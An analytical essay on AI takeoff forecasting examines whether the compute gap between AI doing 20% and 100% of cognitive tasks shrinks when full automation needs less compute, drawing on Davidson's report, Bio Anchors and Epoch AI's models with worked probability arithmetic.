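# Does the compute gap between partial and full automation of cognitive work depend on how much compute full automation needs?

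## The two compute requirements and the gap between them

Compute-centric forecasting predicts progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from the amount of computation used to train AI systems. It assumes that larger training runs and better algorithms produce systems that can do a growing share of cognitive work. The two most important thresholds in these forecasts are the compute needed to train AI that can do a modest share of that work and the compute needed to train AI that can do all of it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson set the modest share at 20% and guessed that the threshold for full automation is about 10,000 times higher. He also assumed that this ratio is smaller if full automation needs relatively little compute. The question is whether that assumption is right, or whether the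 ratio is the same however much compute full automation needs.

The gap matters because it largely determines how much warning the world gets before full automation. Governments and companies would find it hard to ignore AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work, and they would have from then until full automation to react. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* lists what is lost if this interval is short, including clear early evidence of danger and the chance to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. A short interval also leaves less time for the technology to spread beyond its first developers, which makes a concentration of power more likely. If the gap shrinks when the full requirement is low, the worlds where full automation comes early also have the least warning. If it does not shrink, a low full requirement implies that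 AI able to do 20% of the work comes sooner still.

The gap also affects when full automation arrives. If the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a wide gap means that AI good enough to speed up AI research arrives early, and its help brings full automation forward. When Davidson experimented with his own model, he found that shortening the interval between partial and full automation by two years delayed full automation by three years.

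### Effective compute

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication on a chip. The totals are so large that forecasters write them in powers of ten: 1e36 is a 1 followed by 36 zeros, and each factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM). A raw count of operations leaves out the fact that algorithms improve. If a new method trains the same system with half the operations, a fixed stock of chips goes twice as far. Davidson therefore works with a product:

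effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to 2020 algorithms, which are assigned a value of 1. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software.

A requirement of 1e36 FLOP therefore means that 1e36 operations would have been enough with the ideas of 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design a training run. This experiment is hypothetical, and nobody could have come close to performing it. The largest publicly known run in July 2022, probably the one behind Google's language model PaLM, took about 3e24 FLOP.

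The framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for full automation in 2020, and that later algorithmic progress only reduces the amount needed. If full automation needs a type of AI that no amount of scaling could have produced from the ideas of 2020, then no such amount exists and the gap is undefined. The framework also doesn't treat training data and simulated environments as separate inputs. Davidson lists both points among its limitations.

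### What counts as doing 20% of the work

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes more than office work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in how the leak looks and sounds, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do next, but not physically turning the wrench. Tasks are the smallest steps into which a job divides, so the framework doesn't need to cover an AI that does only part of a task.

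Since some tasks matter far more than others, Davidson weights each by its economic value in 2020, which he measures by what people earned while doing it:

weight of task *T* = (total pay people earn while doing *T*) / (total pay people earn)

An hour that a surgeon spends reading a scan therefore counts for more than an hour of data entry, in proportion to the two people's wages. "20% of cognitive tasks" means tasks whose weights add up to 20%, however many there are. He admits that the measure has weaknesses, since the percentage of tasks AI can perform is hard to observe and the economy keeps adding tasks that did not exist in 2020.

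AI counts as able to *readily perform* a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the engineering and workflow changes needed to use AI for it, and could make them within a year if they treated it as a priority. A system that could draft a company's contracts only after three years of reorganising its files does not meet this standard. The one-year limit especially affects the lower threshold, because fitting AI into part of a job is often awkward, and an AI that organisations can adopt within a year has to be better than one that requires a longer reorganisation of the workplace.

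The *full-automation requirement* is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether it is one system or many narrower ones working together, and he calls this quantity the AGI training requirement. The *partial-automation requirement* is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of these tasks. The *compute gap*, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is the full requirement divided by the partial one, expressed in OOMs.

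Automating a task takes more than being able to perform it. If an AI can perform half of all tasks but there are only enough chips to run one copy, humans will still do nearly all of that work. *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example that if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only once it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. The two training requirements and the gap between them concern which tasks AI can perform. The duration Davidson reports, which he calls takeoff, is the time from 20% to 100% automation, so it also depends on the supply of chips for running AI.

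At Davidson's central estimates, the difference hardly matters. If a training run of 1e36 FLOP lasts four months, or about 1e7 seconds, its chips perform 1e29 FLOP per second. Davidson guesses that one copy of the finished system needs 1e16 FLOP per second, so the same chips could run ten trillion copies. If the full requirement were 1e28 FLOP and each copy needed the same compute to run, the chips could run only a hundred thousand copies, far too few to replace the world's workforce. The difference therefore matters when the full requirement is low, which is also the case where the size of the gap is disputed. In that case, a narrow compute gap would not guarantee an equally quick transition to full automation.

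The training compute needed for full automation also depends on how much compute is used to run the model. Letting a trained model think for longer, or generate many answers and submit the best, can substitute for a larger training run. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more. His full-automation requirement doesn't include this reduction.

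### Why the lower threshold is 20%

Davidson wanted a starting point at which AI has a massive economic effect but hasn't yet transformed everything. He rejected 5% because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for all of it. He rejected 50% because AI's impact might already be close to transformative by then. He calls his choice of 20%, from the range in between, "fairly arbitrary".

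World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so a fifth of that half is $10 trillion a year. Davidson notes that this rough figure is somewhat high, because many tasks have a physical component, and somewhat low, because AI would probably produce more at these tasks than the people it replaced. In 2023 he estimated the market for AI at $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which suggested to him that AI could then readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

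He could have defined the interval by economic growth instead, say from the year world output grows by 5% to the year it grows by 30%. Growth is easier to measure, but regulation and slow adoption can hold it down long after AI has become capable, and a forecaster interested in warning time wants to know about the capability. Because he chose task percentages, every estimate of the gap depends on the 20% convention. A lower starting point would widen the gap by an amount that depends on how difficulty is distributed across tasks.

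### A landscape under rising water

In a 1997 passage reprinted on the page *AI: The Great Flood*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are its lowlands, theorem proving and chess its foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction its mountain peaks. Computers' capability is water that gradually covers this land. Moravec (1998) also linked this capability to computing power, arguing in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

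Davidson adapts the picture by making the surface area of each region proportional to the economic value of its tasks in 2020. Height represents the effective compute that AI needs for a task, and each step up the slope is one order of magnitude. The partial-automation requirement is the water level at which a fifth of the land is submerged, and the full-automation requirement is the level at which the last summit is submerged. The compute gap is the difference between the two levels.

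Height in this landscape represents how hard a task is for machines, which corresponds poorly to how hard people find it. Erdil (2024) observes in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which few people can do in their heads, while algorithms did not match people at marking out a cat in a photograph until the 2010s. A forecaster therefore cannot estimate the height of the 20% line from a list of jobs that people find easy.

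The compute needed for full automation depends only on the most demanding task, while the compute needed for partial automation depends on how requirements vary among the less demanding ones. If full automation needs less compute than expected, should we also change our estimate of the compute needed to automate 20% of cognitive work, and if so, by how much?

### Where the 2023 estimates come from

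Davidson took his estimate of the compute needed for full automation from Bio Anchors, a report that Ajeya Cotra drafted at Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth roughly tenfold. She based her estimates on biological anchors, such as the computation of the human brain. A standard median estimate puts this at about 1e15 FLOP per second, which is a rough guide to how much computation a comparably able model would perform. Multiplying that by the amount of training the model needs gives a total. The amount of training depends, among other things, on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Other anchors give other totals, up to the computation that evolution performed in producing human brains, so the result is a wide probability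 distribution over requirements. Bio Anchors then projects spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when the largest training run will exceed the requirement.

Bio Anchors' median requirement for AI that transforms the economy is 1e35 FLOP. Davidson raised this by one order of magnitude (OOM), to 1e36, for full automation because he considered AI that can do every cognitive task harder to build. His best guess for the gap between partial and full automation is 4 OOMs, though anything from about 1 to about 8 is plausible. That puts the requirement for partial automation, defined as 20% of cognitive tasks, at 1e32. The largest training run in 2022 used 3e24 FLOP, about 7.5 OOMs below the partial-automation requirement and about 11.5 below the full-automation requirement.

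These are rough starting points from 2023, and Davidson describes the evidence about the gap as weak. According to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the contested premises of Bio Anchors have held up, but its headline forecast of AGI around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". The forecast could be too late because the estimated requirement is too high or because effective compute grows faster than projected, so the failed date alone doesn't show how far off 1e36 is. It is still a reason to take much lower requirements seriously, and to ask how the gap would change if the requirement were lower.

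### From a gap to a number of years

A gap is a distance, and turning it into time requires a speed:

takeoff time ≈ compute gap / growth of effective compute in the largest training run

Effective compute in the largest run is the product of spending on the run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. In an example from *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency at 40% each, for a total of 110%. This rate compounds continuously, so effective compute triples each year, which is a little under 0.5 OOMs. A gap of 6 OOMs then takes about 13 years to cross. Davidson's best-guess gap is 4 OOMs, which takes 8 years to cross in his simple calculation. That calculation uses an average speed of about 0.5 OOMs a year and ignores any help from AI in developing AI.

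But the speed is not constant. At first, developers can devote a rising fraction of the world's AI chips to the largest run, which adds about 1 OOM in this calculation before the fraction reaches a ceiling. The rest has to come from better chips, better algorithms and higher overall spending, at about 0.4 OOMs a year. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the remaining 3 take seven or eight years, while with a gap of 2 OOMs, the remaining 1 takes two to three. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by well over half, so an error in estimating the gap matters more than the plain formula suggests.

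The speed of crossing the gap also depends on the full requirement. If AGI is easy to train, the largest run will still be using a small fraction of the world's chips when AI reaches the 20% mark, which leaves more room to increase its compute quickly. Davidson therefore has two separate arguments that easier AGI means a faster takeoff, one that the gap is smaller and one that it is crossed faster. The second could hold even if the gap stayed at 4 OOMs whatever the full requirement.

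To replace the constant speed with something more realistic, Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a simulation of the world economy. The research institute Epoch AI coded the model and put it online, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. At each time step, the FTM computes the effective compute in the largest training run and estimates the share of tasks AI can perform at that level by interpolating between the 20% and 100% requirements. AI then takes over those tasks where there are enough chips to run it. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI, and lets plentiful AI only partly make up for scarce labour or equipment. The resulting output determines how much chips and algorithms improve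 and how much money is available for training, and the cycle repeats. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, human investment alone crosses the 4 OOMs in about 12 years, and help from partly capable AI cuts this to about 5. The FTM takes the full-automation requirement and the gap as separate inputs and derives the partial-automation requirement from them, so lowering the full requirement from 1e36 to 1e30 while leaving the gap at 4 OOMs also lowers the 20% requirement from 1e32 to 1e26.

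## What it means for the gap to depend on the full-automation requirement

Davidson estimates a smaller gap when he assumes that full automation needs less compute. In *Takeoff speeds report*, his best guess is 4 OOMs before he takes the full requirement into account. It drops to 2–3 OOMs if full automation needs only 1e30 FLOP and rises to 5–6 if it needs 1e38 or more. A table of forecasts in the report's summary pairs a requirement of 1e33 FLOP with a gap of 3 OOMs, 1e36 with 4 and 1e39 with 6.

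All of these numbers are judgements he reached by weighing eight rough considerations, and nobody has measured the gap at any requirement. But they are precise enough to show how strongly he thinks the gap depends on the requirement. The natural measure of this is the *slope*, the number of OOMs by which the expected gap widens when the full requirement rises by one OOM. Between requirements of 1e30 and 1e38, the midpoints of his ranges rise from 2.5 to 5.5 OOMs. That is 3 OOMs of gap over 8 OOMs of requirement, a slope of about 0.4. Other choices within his ranges give slopes from 0.25 to 0.5. The pairs in the summary table give 3 OOMs of gap over 6 of requirement, a slope of 0.5.

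### Why "independent" is ambiguous

Let *R* be the base-10 logarithm of the full requirement, *S* the logarithm of the partial requirement, and *G* the gap in OOMs. A full requirement of 1e36 means *R* = 36. Since dividing two numbers amounts to subtracting their logarithms,

*G* = *R* − *S*

If we learn that the highest summit in Moravec's landscape is 6 OOMs lower than we thought, we have to revise our estimate of the 20% waterline, the gap, or both. If the waterline is also 6 OOMs lower, the gap is unchanged. If it is lower by less than that, the gap is smaller, and if it is lower by more, the gap is wider.

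The same holds for averages. If *R* rises by one OOM, the expected changes in *S* and *G* must add up to one OOM, so

slope of *G* on *R* + slope of *S* on *R* = 1

It follows that *R* cannot be independent of both *S* and *G* unless we know *R* exactly. To see this formally, take the covariance of each side of *R* = *S* + *G* with *R*:

Var(*R*) = Cov(*R*, *S*) + Cov(*R*, *G*)

Independence would make both terms on the right zero, and then the variance of *R* would be zero too.

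"Assume independence unless there is evidence otherwise" does not settle the question, because two different kinds of independence each sound like a modest default. If the ratio between the two requirements is independent of the full requirement, the slope is 0. If the difficulty of the first fifth of tasks is independent of the difficulty of the last task, the slope is 1. Anyone who is uncertain about *R* has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

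Davidson rejects both, since his partial requirement also rises with the full one. Subtracting his gaps from his requirements puts the 20% mark at 1e27 to 1e28 if full automation needs 1e30, and at 1e32 to 1e33 if it needs 1e38. He also says in *Takeoff speeds report* that he would generally want the 20% mark above 1e27 and probably above 1e28, but lower if he knew that full automation needed only 1e30. He does assume that easier AGI means a smaller gap, but when he lowers his estimate of the full requirement, the partial requirement falls by at least half as many orders of magnitude, and the gap shrinks by the rest.

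### Three reference cases

Three simple rules are useful for comparison, each set to agree with Davidson's central guess of a 4-OOM gap at 1e36.

With a *constant gap*, the partial requirement is always 10,000 times lower than the full one, and the slope is 0. With a *constant partial requirement*, the 20% mark stays at 1e32 FLOP whatever the full requirement is, and the slope is 1. With a *fixed share*, the gap is a set percentage of the distance in OOMs from a baseline, such as the largest training run so far, to the full requirement, and the slope equals that percentage. A full requirement of 1e36 FLOP is 11.5 OOMs above the 3e24 FLOP run of 2022, so a 4-OOM gap is about 35% of the distance.

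The table shows the gap in OOMs under each rule, with the partial requirement in brackets.

| | Full requirement 1e30 | 1e33 | 1e36 | 1e39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 4 (1e26) | 4 (1e29) | 4 (1e32) | 4 (1e35) |
| Constant partial requirement | impossible | 1 (1e32) | 4 (1e32) | 7 (1e32) |
| Fixed share of 35% | 1.9 (1e28.1) | 3.0 (1e30) | 4 (1e32) | 5.0 (1e34) |
| Davidson | 2–3 (1e27 to 1e28) | 3 (1e30) | 4 (1e32) | 6 (1e33) |

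AI that can do every task can also do the easiest fifth, so the partial requirement can never exceed the full one. The constant partial requirement breaks this rule when the full requirement is 1e30, so a slope of exactly 1 can't hold over the whole range of requirements that forecasters take seriously, though a constant gap logically could.

Davidson's estimates are closest to the fixed share. Epoch AI built this rule explicitly into *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation. By default the gap is 55% of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 5e25 FLOP, and a full requirement of 1e36.5. The distance is 10.8 OOMs and the gap 5.9. A user who lowers the full requirement to 1e33 and leaves the share alone gets a gap of 4.0 OOMs, and a user who raises it to 1e41 gets 8.4. (Epoch AI counts effective compute relative to 2025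 algorithms, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson's.)

The slope here is 0.55, but this gap starts from AI being able to do 10% of tasks rather than 20%. In the equation that links compute to automation, the percentage stays at 10% until the largest training run reaches the start of the gap, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. The 20% mark is therefore a ninth of the way through the gap, and the slope for a gap measured from that mark is eight-ninths of 0.55, or about 0.49, almost the same as in Davidson's summary table.

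I would not count this as independent support for Davidson, because the argument behind the 55% estimates the partial requirement at only one value of the full requirement, and all three rules can fit that estimate. Epoch AI cites forecasts that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade, and notes that a decade of scaling at current rates adds about 5 OOMs. That puts the partial requirement at around 1e30.5, which is 6 OOMs below the default full requirement. That gap is about 55% of the 11 OOMs between current compute and the full requirement. Because Epoch AI stored this estimate in the model as a ratio, the gap changes by 0.55 OOMs for each OOM change in the full requirement. If it had stored the 1e30.5 instead, lowering the full requirement would shrink the gap one for one, and if it had stored the 6 OOMs, the gap would not change.

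If the baseline is the largest run to date, a fixed share makes the gap shrink as runs grow, even though the tasks are no easier. For example, if the largest run grows to 1e27 and a forecaster updates the baseline but keeps the 55%, the gap below 1e36.5 falls from 5.9 to 5.2 OOMs. The rule can therefore summarise someone's beliefs at a particular date, but not a stable fact about tasks.

### Why the slope depends on where the uncertainty comes from

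What would make the slope 0.1 and not 0.9? Suppose that two things determine how much compute full automation needs. One is a *shared factor* that multiplies the requirement of every task alike, such as how efficiently neural networks learn compared with brains. The other is a *hard-task factor* that raises the requirement only for the hardest tasks, for example because they need much longer training episodes. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, so with *A* for the shared factor and *B* for the hard-task factor,

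*R* = *A* + *B*
*S* = *A*
*G* = *R* − *S* = *B*

*A* includes the compute that the easier tasks typically need, so a central guess might be *A* = 32 and *B* = 4. On Moravec's landscape, changing *A* raises or lowers all the land, while changing *B* moves only the peaks.

We don't observe *A* and *B* separately. We learn that *R* is lower than expected, and have to work out how much of the surprise to attribute to each. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected gap is a straight-line function of *R*, and its slope is the covariance of *G* and *R* divided by the variance of *R*. Since *G* = *B*, and *B* is independent of *A*, the covariance is just the variance of *B*. So

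slope = Var(*B*) / [Var(*A*) + Var(*B*)]

In words, the slope is the hard-task factor's share of our total uncertainty about the full requirement. Three examples, with standard deviations in OOMs:

| Standard deviation of shared factor | Standard deviation of hard-task factor | Slope | Expected gap if full requirement is 1e30 | Expected gap if it is 1e39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
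| 2 | 2 | 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 / (1 + 9) = 0.9 | −1.4 | 6.7 |

The total uncertainty about *R* is almost the same in all three rows, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. We therefore can't infer the slope from a probability distribution over the full requirement alone, which is all Bio Anchors gives. We also need to know the reasons for the uncertainty. We would get Davidson's slope of 0.4 to 0.5 if the hard-task factor were about as uncertain as the shared factor, or slightly less so.

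The reason for expecting a low requirement matters in the same way. An unnamed reviewer of Davidson's report writes in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that they would not be surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% of its cortical synapse count. That would plausibly reduce the compute needed for easy and hard tasks alike, so it gives little reason to expect a smaller gap. The reviewer also thinks that a new prompting trick or architecture might soon carry AI "over the finish line". Such a trick lowers the full-automation requirement if experts could have found it in 2020 with enough compute to experiment. If it also helps mainly with the hardest tasks, the gap shrinks by nearly as much as the requirement does. People who agree that full automation needs 1e30 FLOP could therefore still have good reasons to expect different gaps.

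The formula is a simplification, and three of its assumptions matter.

Normal distributions allow negative gaps, such as the −1.4 in the table, but the real gap can't be negative. If we rule out negative values, the expected gap at 1e30 rises from −1.4 to 0.4 OOMs, and in the row with equal standard deviations it rises from 1.0 to 1.6. The line then bends, with the gap shrinking more slowly at low full-automation requirements because it can't fall below zero. The pairs in Davidson's summary table bend the same way, with a slope of a third below 1e36 and two thirds above it. He rounds to whole OOMs, though, so the bend may not mean much.

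Some factors could also raise the partial requirement alone, such as the difficulty of fitting AI into part of a job. If such a factor is independent of *R*, adding it to *S* makes the gap more uncertain but doesn't change the slope. Davidson's wide range for the gap, 1 to 8 OOMs, is therefore not in itself evidence of a steep slope.

Finally, the two factors might not be independent. In the first row of the table, where the standard deviations are 3 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the factors would raise the slope from 0.1 to about 0.19. A correlation of −0.5 would lower it to about −0.07, so easier full automation would go with a slightly wider gap. I don't know of a good argument for a negative correlation, but it is consistent with the identity *G* = *R* − *S*.

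### Causes and observations

So far, "depends" has meant only that a forecaster who changes their mind about *R* should also change their mind about *G*. This could be true for two quite different reasons, and Davidson uses both.

One reason the gap could depend on the full-automation requirement is that both have a common cause in how AI training works. Davidson's forecasts use simulations that draw the inputs at random, with a built-in "medium correlation" between the full requirement and the gap. He explains that if full automation turns out to need long-horizon training or another compute-intensive method, it becomes more likely that AI can do 20% of tasks with far less compute. This is the hard-task factor *B*, which raises both *R* and *G*, and would do so even if nobody had ever trained an AI system.

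The other reason is that AI could not do a fifth of all cognitive work in 2022, so the partial requirement, *S*, must be above the largest training run of that year. This can make the gap correlate with *R* even if there is no causal connection between them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that *R* is equally likely to be 30 or 36, and that the gap, independently, is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 OOMs. Of the six combinations, the forecaster has to discard *R* = 30 with a gap of 6, because it puts the 20% mark at 1e24 FLOP, below the 3e24 FLOP run of 2022. The expected gap is then 3 OOMs at *R* = 30 but still 4 at *R* = 36, a slope of about 0.17 OOMs of gap per OOM of *R*.

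Davidson's simulation does this on a larger scale. He discards and replaces any draw that implies AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

The same observation also raises the chance that the full requirement is high from 50% to 60%, because three of the five combinations left in the example have *R* = 36. Davidson prevents this in his simulation by keeping the drawn value of *R* and redrawing only the other inputs. He does this because Bio Anchors had already adjusted its distribution to reflect that AI in 2020 was not close to transformative, and a second adjustment would double-count that evidence. But in his strongest case for a slow takeoff, he suggests using the gap to put a lower bound on the full requirement, instead of using the requirement to put an upper bound on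 the gap, as he normally would. If we have good evidence that the gap is wide, the fact that current systems can't do a fifth of the work is a reason to doubt that *R* is low. Whether to infer the requirement from the gap or the gap from the requirement depends on which we know more about.

It matters which kind of dependence this is, partly because one kind changes over time. With a full requirement *R* of 1e30, the 2022 run limits the gap to at most 5.5 OOMs. If the largest run reaches 1e27 in effective compute and AI still can't do a fifth of the work, the maximum falls to 3 OOMs. The correlation between the gap and *R* gets stronger as training runs grow, even though the tasks are no harder or easier than before. This kind of dependence also matters only when *R* is fairly low. At 1e39, the 2022 run rules out only gaps above 14.5 OOMs, which nobody was proposing. A hard-task factor doesn't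 change as training runs grow, and it would matter just as much at 1e39 as at 1e30.

Davidson's conditional estimates of the gap mix evidence from current AI with causal reasons. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he says that his guess falls to 2–3 OOMs when the full-automation requirement is 1e30 because the full requirement and the limits of current AI "bite hard", which is mostly an argument from observation. His guess rises to 5–6 OOMs at 1e38 because long horizons and differences in training cost between domains seem more important to him there, and these are causes. The overall slope of 0.4 therefore combines two separate effects, one at each end of the range. A forecaster who built the whole slope into a simulation as a correlation, and then also discarded the draws that current AI contradicts, would count the evidence from current AI twice. Davidson's own simulation avoids this only if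 the size of its "medium correlation" reflects training cost alone. Training cost is the only reason he gives for the correlation, but he does not say how he chose its size.

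## What current AI systems imply about the gap

The AI of 2022 could not do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, so the size of the largest training run puts a ceiling on the gap. That ceiling is lower if full automation needs less compute. This is the most direct argument for Davidson's assumption, and the one he relies on most. In *Takeoff speeds report* he gives each of his eight considerations a relative weight from 1 to 5, and only the ceiling set by the compute needed for full automation gets a 5. The limits of current AI, which lower that ceiling further, get a 3.

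### The upper bound, premise by premise

The argument goes like this:

1. The largest training run so far used a known amount of effective compute.
2. The resulting AI could not readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks.
3. If that much compute had been enough for 20%, the developers would have got there.
4. So the partial requirement is above the largest run, and the gap is smaller than the distance from the largest run to the full requirement.

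If the largest training run used 3e24 FLOP and full automation needs 1e36, the gap is 36 − 24.5 = 11.5 OOMs. Davidson's summary gives 7.5 OOMs for the same two numbers, which looks like an error. That is also the distance from 3e24 to 1e32, his central estimate for 20% automation. *Takeoff speeds report* gives 12, which is correct apart from rounding. The error doesn't matter, because he goes on to use a different ceiling, 9 OOMs.

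The figure of 9 OOMs comes from a stronger second premise. Davidson thinks that even a run of about 1e27 effective FLOP, 300 times larger than the one in 2022, would not have been enough for 20% automation. The gap is therefore at most 9 OOMs if full automation needs 1e36 effective FLOP, but at most 3 if it needs only 1e30.

That judgement rests partly on his impression of how much each extra OOM improves language models, which he formed by reading papers on scaling and playing with GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he also extrapolates from the economic value of AI, which was doubling about every two years while the largest training run grew by about 1 OOM every two years. He supposes that the systems of 2022 could already add $500 billion a year, or 1% of the value of cognitive work. Getting from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, and so a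 little over four OOMs, which puts the 20% mark somewhere above 3e28.

This calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. Davidson notes that a figure below $500 billion would push the mark up, and the market valuations he cites, without vouching for their reliability, were only $10 billion to $100 billion. Starting from $100 billion puts the 20% mark at about 1e31, and starting from $10 billion puts it at about 3e34, well above his central estimate. But he also points out that the value of AI might grow faster per OOM as systems improve. If it quadrupled with each OOM, starting from $100 billion would put the mark at only 6e27. All of these figures are above 1e27, which is some support for using it as a floor, but they span nearly seven OOMs, so they give little indication of how far above the floor the mark lies.

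The third premise concerns the time developers have to experiment. Davidson's requirements allow experts two to five years of experimentation, which the developers of PaLM, the 2022 model, did not have. Suppose that, given those extra years, they could have achieved with 3e24 FLOP what an ordinary run achieves with 3e25. The failure of an ordinary run at 3e24 would then show only that the partial requirement is above 3e23, which would raise the ceiling on the gap by one OOM. This matters little if the full requirement is 1e36, where the ceiling rises from 11.5 to 12.5 OOMs. At 1e30 it rises from 5.5 to 6.5, which is enough to allow some gaps that would otherwise be ruled out.

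### How much dependence the bound creates

An upper limit on the gap makes a forecaster's estimate of the gap depend on the compute requirement for full automation only if the forecaster had considered wider gaps plausible. A forecaster who was already sure that the gap is 2 OOMs would not change that estimate on learning that it must be below 3.

Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that the gap is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 8 OOMs, however much compute full automation needs, so the average gap is 4.5. The forecaster then judges that partial automation needs more than 1e27. The gap must now be smaller than the distance from 1e27 to the full requirement, so the average depends on that requirement. If full automation needs 1e30, only gaps from 1 to 3 OOMs remain possible, and the average falls to 2. At 1e33, gaps from 1 to 6 remain possible, and the average is 3.5. At 1e36,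 the limit is 9 OOMs, which rules out none of the original range, so the average stays at 4.5.

The table repeats this calculation for other lower bounds on the compute needed for partial automation. The last row gives Davidson's own estimates for comparison. All gaps are in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

| Floor under the partial requirement | Full requirement 1e30 | 1e33 | 1e36 | 1e39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
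| None | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3e24 (largest run of 2022) | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1e27 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1e28 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Davidson's estimates | 2–3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

With a floor of 1e27, the slope is exactly 0.5 for full requirements between 1e28 and 1e35. Each time the requirement rises by an order of magnitude (OOM), the floor allows gaps up to one OOM wider, which raises the average of evenly spread gaps by half an OOM. Above 1e35, the slope is zero.

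Up to 1e36, then, the bound is enough to produce all of the dependence in Davidson's estimates. Those estimates rise by 1 to 2 OOMs between 1e30 and 1e36, while the forecaster's average rises by 2.5 OOMs, even though the forecaster initially believed the gap didn't depend on the full requirement. Between 1e36 and 1e39, Davidson's estimate rises from 4 to 6 OOMs, but the failures of current AI don't justify any of that increase. Any justification for it would have to come from the tasks themselves.

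The even spread from 1 to 8 simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend much on it. A forecaster who starts with a normal distribution around 4 OOMs and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets average gaps of about 2.1, 3.7 and 4.0 OOMs at the first three requirements. The average then changes mostly at requirements below 1e33, because this forecaster initially gave little weight to gaps above 6 OOMs.

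How strictly the forecaster applies the floor matters more. The 3e24 figure comes from an actual training run, while the 1e27 figure is Davidson's guess about a run that nobody had done. If the forecaster with the even spread treats 3e24 as a hard floor but gives partial requirements between 3e24 and 1e27 a quarter of their original weight instead of none, the average gaps become 2.5, 3.8 and 4.5 OOMs. The overall slope from 1e30 to 1e36 then drops from 0.42 to 0.33.

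### Evidence against a wide gap or against a low requirement?

Davidson's simulations apply a version of this bound through their rejection rule, which sets limits of 1% of the economy and 5% of research and development (R&D). The rule is stricter than the plain bound because it rules out 1% automation, while the plain bound rules out 20%. At the FTM's central settings, the 1% mark is about 2 orders of magnitude below the 20% mark, so keeping the 1% mark above 3e24 keeps the 20% mark above roughly 3e26. That is not far from the 1e27 that Davidson reached by intuition.

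The fall in the median gap to 3.3 OOMs is calculated over all draws in the simulation, whatever their full requirement. With a floor near 3e26 on the partial requirement, even an 8-OOM gap is allowed once the full requirement exceeds about 3e34, so the reduction must come mainly from draws below that level. A forecaster who is confident that full automation needs 1e36 therefore has no reason to adopt the 3.3-OOM figure.

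The simulation holds the full requirement fixed when it redraws, but the same evidence can also make a low full requirement less likely. For the forecaster with the even spread, the floor of 1e27 eliminates five-sevenths of the possible gaps if the full requirement is 1e30, two-sevenths if it is 1e33 and none if it is 1e36. If the forecaster initially considered these three requirements equally likely, their probabilities become about 14%, 36% and 50%, in proportion to the share of gaps that remains under each.

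The average gaps at the three requirements are still 2, 3.5 and 4.5 OOMs, and only the weights on the three cases change. The overall average gap is 3.3 OOMs if the forecaster keeps the weights at a third each, as the simulation would, and 3.8 OOMs if the forecaster lets them change. Keeping the weights fixed therefore makes the gap look narrower on average, but doesn't change how it depends on the requirement.

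Davidson is right to worry about double-counting, since Bio Anchors had already allowed for AI being "not close to transformative". But that phrase could cover either of two pieces of evidence, and whether a second adjustment would double-count depends on which one the first reflected. One is that nobody has trained transformative AI, which shows only that the full requirement is above the largest training run and eliminates none of the three requirements in the example. The other is that AI can't do even 1% of tasks. This puts the partial requirement well above the largest run too, and is much stronger evidence against 1e30.

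How a forecaster should divide the update between the gap and the full requirement depends on what they were sure of beforehand. If partial automation needs more than 1e27, someone certain that the gap is 4 OOMs has to conclude that full automation needs more than 1e31, while someone certain that full automation needs 1e30 has to conclude that the gap is less than 3 OOMs. Most people are unsure of both and should revise both. AI's limited abilities so far imply that the gap must be small if AGI is easy, but also that AGI is probably not so easy.

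### When AI reaches the 20% mark

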